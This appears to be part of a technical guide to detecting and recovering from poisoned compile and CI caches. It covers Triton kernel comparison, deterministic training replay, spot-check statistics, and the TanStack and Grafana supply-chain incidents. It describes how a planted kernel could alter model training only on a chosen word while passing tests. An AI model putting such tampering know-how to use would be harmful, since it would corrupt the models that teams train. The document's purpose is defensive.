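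### Compare the entries

Once the choices are fixed, a clean machine can compile the program into an empty folder, and a script can compare that folder with the cache, key by key. For each Triton kernel, the script should compare the generated source, the assembly and the binary. The binary matters most because the GPU runs it, and an attacker could replace it without changing the source or assembly. Yang's checker therefore can't show on its own that a cached kernel is clean, since it reads the assembly and not the machine code.

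The script must compare the files as raw bytes, since unpickling PyTorch's compiled graphs could run hostile code.

Some entries will exist only in the cache. They may come from an older version of the code, or from a part of the program that the clean run never reached, such as an evaluation step or a short final batch. Deleting such an entry causes at most one recompilation. If an entry differs between the two folders, a second clean compilation shows whether it varies even between clean runs, just as a second clean build does for a package.

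Comparing the old cache with the clean one is worth doing even though the team now has a complete clean cache it could use. If the old cache was bad, the runs that used it may be bad too.

Comparing hashes can't reveal a compiler that is faulty or compromised in the same way on both machines, because both will produce the same bad kernel and every hash will match. Compiling with an independently built copy of the compiler can catch a fault introduced in one copy, but not a fault in the compiler's source code.

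### Compare outputs within a tolerance

If a team can't make the kernels match, for instance because the clean machine has a newer compiler, it can run both on the same inputs and accept a small difference between the outputs. It is hard to decide how large a difference to accept.

If a kernel adds *n* numbers one after another, the rounding error is at most about (*n* − 1)·*u*·Σ|*x*|, where *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding and Σ|*x*| is the sum of the numbers' absolute values. If it adds them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, the factor *n* − 1 becomes log₂ *n*, rounded up. In 32-bit arithmetic *u* is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so for 4,096 numbers the limits are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁷ times Σ|*x*|. Two correct kernels, one using each method, can differ by no more than the two limits added together.

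These are worst cases, and real errors are usually much smaller. A better tolerance comes from running several known-good configurations on the test inputs, measuring how far apart their results are, and setting the threshold slightly above that.

The tolerance should be relative to Σ|*x*|, not to the final answer. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a GPU multiplied one row of a matrix alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by up to 1,669. The absolute values of the products add up to about two billion, so the difference is less than one part in a million. It was much larger relative to the answer, which was small because the positive and negative products had largely cancelled.

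The choice of inputs matters as much as the tolerance. Yang and colleagues found a bug in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library for matrix multiplication, that drops the last few terms of a sum at certain sizes. It affected 60 of the 110,813 random matrix shapes in one of their tests. A check of 100 shapes drawn the same way would find it only about 5% of the time, and a 95% chance would take about 5,500 shapes. (They note that PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't reach the faulty code.)

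Simple inputs made the bug easy to see. When every number in both matrices is 1, each result should equal the number of terms in the sum. The library returned 8,640 for a sum of 8,648 terms, and rounding can't explain a difference of eight.

Testing on ordinary inputs won't reliably detect a kernel that someone designed to misbehave only rarely. The false loss kernel described earlier can match the real one bit for bit on any test without the chosen word, so it would pass even with a tolerance of zero. Comparing the two binaries would reveal the difference.

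### Replay part of the training run

Replaying part of a training run tests the kernels, the libraries and the data loading together. The team takes a checkpoint, repeats the next training steps on clean nodes with an empty compile cache, and compares the resulting weights with those of the original run. Comparing the weights by hash requires deterministic training, with a fixed data order, fixed kernels and a fixed order for combining updates across GPUs.

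For *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and recorded a hash of the training state at every step. They also rewrote the mathematical operations so that a single machine, even one with a different type of processor, can repeat any step and get the same bits. The run restarted several times from earlier checkpoints, and they confirmed that it had resumed correctly by comparing hashes on the repeated steps.

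An ordinary PyTorch version of the same training ran 6.8 times as fast on one node and 5.2 times as fast on six. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, and a typical step in the main part of the run took 28 seconds. Replaying 100 such steps would take about 47 minutes on the original 48 GPUs, or about 37 hours on one GPU at the same speed per GPU.

A team that replays only on its own type of GPU may have much less overhead, since its results don't need to match across different kinds of hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic kernels from pre-training through to inference with "minimal performance overhead". This is a company's description of its own system, but it suggests that determinism doesn't always require as much overhead as in *OPEN-1B*.

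Reinforcement learning complicates this check because the training data includes answers the model generates during the run. A server generates many answers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change which kernel it uses. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times, with settings that should always give the same answer, and got 80 different ones. With kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the batch-independent kernels.

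Xin and colleagues reduced that slowdown by keeping the fast kernels and holding constant only the values that the server uses to choose between them. They tested two models on four GPUs each, with both vLLM and SGLang.

| System | What repeats bit for bit | Time compared with the ordinary system |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels in vLLM | A model's answers, whatever else is in the batch | 1.6 times |
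| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, as Xin and colleagues measured them | The same | 1.67 to 10.3 times per token |
| Xin and colleagues' *Detent* | The same, and the trainer's scores for those answers | 1.04 to 1.17 times per token |
| Donaghy and colleagues' *OPEN-1B* | Every training step, across different hardware | 5.2 times on six nodes, before hashing |

A deterministic replay that loads the same false cache entry as the original run will reproduce exactly the same wrong weights, so the clean nodes need an empty cache. A replay also doesn't check its starting checkpoint, so it can't detect anything that went wrong before that checkpoint was saved.

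An exact replay can catch the false loss kernel if one of the replayed steps contains the chosen word and the change reaches the weights. A team that can't train deterministically has to compare loss curves instead, which may look normal.

### What a spot check can find

Rechecking every entry takes time, so a team may recheck only a random sample. If one entry in a cache of 2,000 is incorrect and the team recompiles 100 at random, the chance that the sample includes the incorrect one is 100/2,000, or 5%.

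If *f* of *N* entries are false and the team checks *n*, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − C(*N* − *f*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If 20 of the 2,000 entries are false, checking 100 gives a 64% chance of finding at least one. If 100 are false, the chance is more than 99%.

Spot checks are therefore good at finding widespread faults, such as a bad library on the machine that filled the cache, but poor at finding one entry that an attacker chose to falsify. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false entry among the 2,000, the team would have to check 1,900 of them.

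These figures assume that checking an entry always reveals the fault. If the check compares outputs and detects the fault in this kernel only one time in ten, the 5% falls to 0.5%.

Repeating the spot check helps, especially if the team works through the list instead of drawing a new sample each time. At 100 entries a day, a full pass takes 20 days and is certain to reach an entry that stays in place. Independent random samples would miss that entry 36% of the time over the same 20 days. But a production run that restarts on the second day may load the entry long before anyone checks it.

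For a compile cache, sampling is usually not worthwhile, because recompiling every entry on one node takes so little computing time. Sampling makes more sense for a large software project with thousands of hours of cached build results, or for training steps, where checking 1% of a run takes roughly 1% of the original computing time.

Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each replay a few of the 80,957 steps in their run, so that together they cover all of them. If the volunteers choose steps at random, this would take about 960,000 replays on average, because they would often repeat one another's work. A shared list of unchecked steps would reduce that to 80,957.

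A team that can check only part of a cache should start with the entries that its releases and production runs load. It should also check a random sample of the rest, so that an attacker can't predict which entries will go unchecked.

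## Recovering after a cache or a machine comes under suspicion

When a check finds a false cache entry or an outsider reports a malicious release, deleting the suspect entry should be one of the last steps. A job may already have read it, leaked its credentials and published something, and deleting the entry undoes none of that.

### The order of work

1. Stop writes, and pause the jobs that read the cache or run on the machine.
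2. Preserve copies of the entry, the logs and the machine's disk as evidence.
3. Find every job that read the entry or ran on the machine, then everything those jobs wrote, then the jobs that read that.
4. Revoke every credential those jobs could reach.
5. Purge the entry, its copies and the machine.
6. Rebuild from clean inputs.

Stopping writes comes first, partly because deleting a bad entry frees its key, and an attacker who can still write may save another bad entry under it. Disabling the workflows in GitHub's settings is safer than editing them, because committing an edit to `main` may start a release.

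The cache listing shows when a job last restored each entry. Copying a suspect entry can overwrite that time, so the team should save the listing first. A restored archive can also overwrite other files, so the copying job should hold no secrets, run on a throwaway machine and download the archive without unpacking it.

Revoking credentials can't wait for a complete list of affected jobs, because a thief may already be using the credentials. But according to NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026), the malware in the TanStack campaign could wipe the user's home directory when someone revoked the token it had stolen. The owner of an infected machine should therefore take a snapshot of it and switch it off before revoking the token from another machine. OSV's *MAL-2026-3469*, an advisory about another package from that campaign, also tells victims to replace their secrets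 from a different computer, and warns that removing the package may not remove everything the attacker installed.

Purging must also remove copies of the bad entry. A job that restored the entry through a fallback key may have saved its contents under a new key, and nodes may hold local copies of a shared compile cache. Starting the new cache under a different key prefix or in a new folder keeps later jobs from using any copies the team missed. The team should then rebuild, without a cache, every release that an affected job produced, and publish each one under a new version number.

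### What TanStack did

TanStack's maintainers took these steps in a different order on 11 May 2026. According to Linsley, the outside researcher's report at about 19:50 UTC listed only 14 of the 42 malicious packages. About 20 minutes later, a maintainer removed everyone else's push access in case an attacker had compromised a colleague's computer. At about 20:30 the team asked npm to remove the packages. By about 21:00 it had scanned all 295 TanStack packages, settled the final count and begun deprecating the bad versions, which warns people who install them. At 21:30 it identified the vulnerable workflow, deleted every cache entry in every TanStack repository and merged a fix.

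Removing push rights may also have prevented a third batch of malicious packages, a benefit the team probably hadn't planned. Every push to `main` started the release workflow, which could have used the poisoned store that stayed in the cache for another 80 minutes.

Deleting all the entries at once was safe for users, but it made the investigation harder. Linsley lists two open questions: whether the attacker had also poisoned a separate npm cache, which held six duplicate entries, and whether any job had used them. The job logs might still show a restore, but investigators would need a copy of the entries to see what was in them, and Linsley doesn't mention keeping one. His timeline also doesn't mention replacing the release workflow's own stored secrets, though the team may have done this without recording it. The identity token that the attacker used would have expired by itself.

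The attack also left malicious code outside the cache. The malicious packages fetched their code from a commit in a fork of TanStack's repository, and GitHub can keep serving such a commit through other forks after its branch is gone. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the packages, because npm doesn't let maintainers unpublish a package that others depend on, so people could still install them until npm removed them.

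### What Grafana Labs missed

Grafana Labs, which makes open-source monitoring software, was one of the campaign's victims. The malicious code first ran on its self-hosted runners at 19:21, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). That was less than a minute after the first packages appeared, and more than two hours before TanStack emptied its caches.

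The company noticed the activity the same day and replaced a large number of GitHub workflow tokens. Grafana Labs (2026) reported on 19 May that it had missed one token, and that the attackers had compromised a workflow it had judged unaffected. At 07:21 on 14 May, 60 hours after the malicious code first ran, an attacker used the missed token to make a commit through one of the company's bot accounts. That afternoon the attacker began copying the company's repositories. Grafana's security team learned of the theft on 16 May, after a ransom demand appeared, and the company did not pay.

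In its broader second response, Grafana suspended every GitHub application within four hours of confirming the theft, including those with no signs of misuse. It found the root cause the next day, almost six days after the first malicious run, and only then had a complete list of the malicious runs and the secrets they had exposed. It also froze non-critical code changes, and reopened each repository only after reviewing it fully and switching it to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

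On 11 May the company replaced only the credentials used by workflows it judged to be affected, and one wrong judgement left the attackers with a working token. It is safer to start with every secret that any job on those runners could reach during the period. GitHub says that since 2021 its audit log has recorded which secrets each job received, so customers on its Enterprise plan can get much of this list there. At launch, these records were available only through the API, not on the web page.

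A credential may still be unsafe after a quiet first few days, because the person who stole it may not be the one who uses it. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that the group behind the campaign sold stolen data or worked with extortion groups. Vanderlee and Carrera write for Google, whose incident-response firm, Mandiant, also audited Grafana's investigation.

Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories that reach users. That finding is narrower than Grafana's statement that nobody altered its codebase. The company's own timeline lists a malicious commit and the reversal of changes made through the compromised application accounts.

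### What GitHub records about its cache

An investigator needs records to find the jobs that wrote or read a cache entry, and GitHub keeps few for its cache. trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write* claims that, as of mid-2026, GitHub's audit log does not record cache saves or restores on any plan.

GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, in the version for Enterprise Server 3.8, describes an event called `actions_cache.delete`. This is the only event in the cache category in GitHub's lists for Enterprise Server 3.14 and for GitHub AE, a hosted edition for large companies. github.com may log different events today, so an administrator should search its current list for `actions_cache`.

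In version 3.14, the deletion event records the entry's key, version and scope, and the account that deleted it. It covers deletions through GitHub's REST API. As worded, it would not cover entries that GitHub discards when the cache is full, so an attacker who fills the cache to push out a legitimate entry would probably leave no such event.

Other records can fill part of the gap:

| Record | Who wrote the entry | Who read it | Main limit |
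|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | The standard cache action prints the key it saved | It also prints the key it restored | Code that calls the cache service directly need not print anything |
| Cache listing | Key, branch, size and creation time, but not the job | Only the time of the latest restore | The record disappears with the entry |
| Audit log (Enterprise plan) | Which jobs ran and which secrets they received | The same | No cache saves or restores |
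| Filesystem audit log, for caches on disk | The account, the process and the time | The same, if the rule includes reads | Someone must turn it on beforehand |

These commands save the cache listing and the log of one attempt at a run:

```bash
gh api --paginate "repos/$REPO/actions/caches" > caches.json
gh run view "$RUN_ID" --attempt "$N" --log > "run-$RUN_ID-$N.log"
```

The attempt number matters because a re-run keeps the original run's number. Linsley lists one of TanStack's two malicious release runs as attempt 4. Searching by a run's original creation date could miss a later attempt that restored the bad entry.

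Until October 2026, GitHub kept the record of each workflow run for more than 400 days. GitHub's *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026) announced that from 1 October these records would follow the same retention setting as logs, which defaults to 90 days and cannot be set higher for public repositories. Raising the limit does not restore deleted records, so a team that suspects an old cache entry should export the remaining records before doing anything else.

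trackr.live recommends a scheduled job that saves the cache listing and compares it with the previous copy. This is cheap, and in TanStack's case the poisoned entry sat in the cache for almost eight hours before a release loaded it, so an hourly job would have had at least seven chances to notice it. The suggested warning sign, an unusual change in size, would probably not have worked. The malware in the published packages was about 2.3 MB, while the cache entry was 1.1 GB, so adding a file of that size would have changed the total by about 0.2%. Checking new entries on `main` against the run history, as recommended earlier, is a better test.

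GitHub's 2026 roadmap includes an event stream that would report on runs, jobs and the actions they use, but the announcement does not list cache writes. GitHub is also testing a network firewall that logs outbound traffic from each run. If that log includes connections to the cache service, it could show which job uploaded an entry, but GitHub hasn't said whether it includes them.

On a training cluster, the administrator can record access directly. Linux's audit system logs every attempt to open a file in a watched folder:

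```bash
auditctl -w /shared/compile-cache -p rwa -k compile-cache
ausearch -k compile-cache -i
```

The first command starts the log and the second searches it. The rule records access only on the machine where it runs, so every node that mounts the folder needs it, and the logs should go to a server that jobs can't change. Without such a log, the file's owner and date give a clue about the writer, though a program can falsify the modification time. The administrator also has to assume that every job that could have computed the same key read the file. For a suspect node, Slurm's accounting records list the jobs that ran there.

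### A false entry in a 60-day training run

Suppose a 60-day run uses 1,024 GPUs at $2 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every four hours. Someone writes a false entry into its compile cache on day 20, and the team finds it on day 45. That puts 25 days of computing in doubt, which cost about $1.23 million, along with 150 checkpoints.

The team should stop the run, remove write access to the cache and copy the folder without loading any of its files. Idle GPUs cost about $49,000 a day, so the team should run the quick checks next.

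Launch logs may shorten the period in doubt, because the entry could affect the run only after the run loaded it, usually at a restart or when the program compiled something new. If the first restart after the entry appeared was on day 23 and nothing had compiled in between, 18 of the 150 checkpoints are clear. The period can also grow, because the entry's date shows when the file appeared, not when the intruder got in. If the intruder had been using a compromised account since day 12, the checkpoint from day 20 is not a safe place to restart.

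Recompiling the entry on a clean machine takes minutes and shows how it differs from a genuine one. The team can then choose between three responses:

| Response | Cost | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the last clean checkpoint | $1.23 million, and the run ends on day 85 | The run loaded an entry that could have changed the weights, and the team can't replay the run exactly, or a replay gave different weights |
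| Replay 15 of the 150 segments | $123,000 and 2.5 days | Training is deterministic, and the entry's effect on the weights is uncertain |
| Keep the model and record the doubt | Almost nothing now | The run never loaded the entry, or the entry was an accident whose effect the team has measured and found harmless |

Rolling back requires a checkpoint that was saved before day 20 and has a recorded hash. The restarted run needs clean nodes and an empty compile cache.

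Replaying one segment, the four hours between two checkpoints, costs about $8,200 on the full cluster. If the false kernel gave wrong results at every step, replaying any one segment would reveal it. If it gave them only on rare examples and altered 15 of the 150 segments, a random sample of 15 would include at least one altered segment 81% of the time. If it altered only one segment, the chance falls to 10%. The sample costs a tenth as much as rolling back, so it is worth running if it has more than a 10% chance of making the rollback unnecessary.

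Replaying all 150 segments takes as much computing as training again, but it can finish much sooner. Retraining has to go in order, whereas each replay starts from a saved checkpoint, so the replays can run at the same time, and five clusters of the same size could finish in five days. If every segment matches, each checkpoint follows exactly from the one before, back to the clean one, and none of them is suspect any longer.

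If one segment doesn't match, every later checkpoint is suspect, even if later segments match, because a replay doesn't check its starting checkpoint. The team has to go back to the checkpoint before the earliest mismatch. If the first mismatch is on day 35 and every earlier segment matched, the team has to repeat only ten days.

Keeping the model is reasonable if the false cache entry turns out to be an ordinary mistake, such as a kernel from a slightly older compiler that gives the same results within rounding. If someone planted the entry, good evaluation scores are not enough to justify keeping the model, because an attacker could build a kernel that leaves the scores unchanged. Finishing the run would also add 90 suspect checkpoints, bringing the total to 240 out of 360.

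The record should list the entry's hash, the dates, the segments the team replayed and the checks it skipped. It should go with the final model and any model later fine-tuned from it, since fine-tuning starts from the same weights.
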